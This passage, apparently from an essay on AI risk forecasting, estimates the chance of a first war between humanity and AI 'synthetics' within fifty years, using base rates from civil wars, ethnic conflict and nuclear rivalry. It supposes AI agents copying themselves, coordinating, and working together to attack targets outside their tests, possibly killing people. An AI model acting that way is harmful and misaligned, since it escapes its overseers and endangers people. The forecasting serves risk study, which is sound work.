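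Steinhardt argues that comparing a new danger with old ones helps to identify what is new about it. Being a new technology is not enough reason to expect a catastrophe, because people have invented many technologies and none has directly caused one by his definition. Past disasters all involved something that either began on a huge scale or could spread, usually by reproducing itself or by organising large groups. AI systems can copy themselves and may be able to coordinate, so he thinks they share more with epidemics and armies than most inventions do. This is a reason to start the estimate above the rate for inventions in general, but the comparison can't show how far above.

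### Making an estimate

The estimate has to begin with an event that observers could recognise. Fearon and Laitin required at least 1,000 deaths in total and, to exclude massacres, at least 100 on each side. For synthetics, the second condition would need a substitute, such as the destruction of computers running many of them. If the event is the first such war, the unit is humanity and its synthetics as a single pair, and the period is the fifty years after synthetics first become strong enough to fight, then the forecast is conditional on synthetics reaching that point.

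The next table lists four possible classes and turns their yearly rates into chances over fifty years, assuming each rate stays constant. Only the rate for the second class fits Paine's result.

| Class | Yearly rate | Over fifty years | Main likeness | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence between African ethnic groups, more groups counted | 0.05% | 2.5% | Unlike groups living side by side | Much of it was smaller than a war |
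| African ethnic groups joining a civil war | 0.35% | 16% | Groups with political aims | Most shared a state with their opponents |
| Nuclear powers, on Hellman's first estimate | 0.2 to 1% | 10 to 39% | Each side could ruin the other | Both sides are human |
| Civil wars starting in a country | 1.9% | 62% | Covers a whole society | Any rebels count, however ordinary |

The estimates range from 2.5 to 62 per cent. The two middle classes seem the closest matches because they involve organised parties capable of serious war, and a forecaster who relied on them would start between about 10 and 40 per cent. Another forecaster could reasonably judge the likeness differently and weigh the classes another way. These figures apply only to the first fifty years. We can't multiply them to cover ten thousand years, because no one has observed any of the classes for anything like that long.

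A forecaster should then adjust for known causes. A sudden shift in power, the lack of any legal standing for synthetics and the absence of a court that both sides accept would all raise the estimate. Mutual dependence and the ability to inspect the other side's intentions would lower it. Nobody has measured how strongly these causes would affect the chance of war with synthetics, so the adjustment will be rough. If they doubled the yearly rate in the second class, its chance over fifty years would rise from 16 to about 30 per cent. However, a forecaster should not adjust for something the class already includes. Many African states gained independence during the years studied by Fearon and Laitin and by Paine, so their figures already reflect some rapid shifts in power.

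A decade of peace should change the estimate very little. If the risk of war is 1 per cent a year, the chance of ten years without one is about 90 per cent. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 99 per cent, so ten years of peace are only weak evidence for the lower figure. Near misses could be much stronger evidence. If agents repeatedly worked together to attack targets outside their tests, the estimate should rise well before any war, especially if an attack killed people. It should fall if such attempts became rarer while agents became more numerous and capable. To work out how often attempts occur, investigators would need to know how many agents companies had run and for how long, including the runs in which nothing happened.
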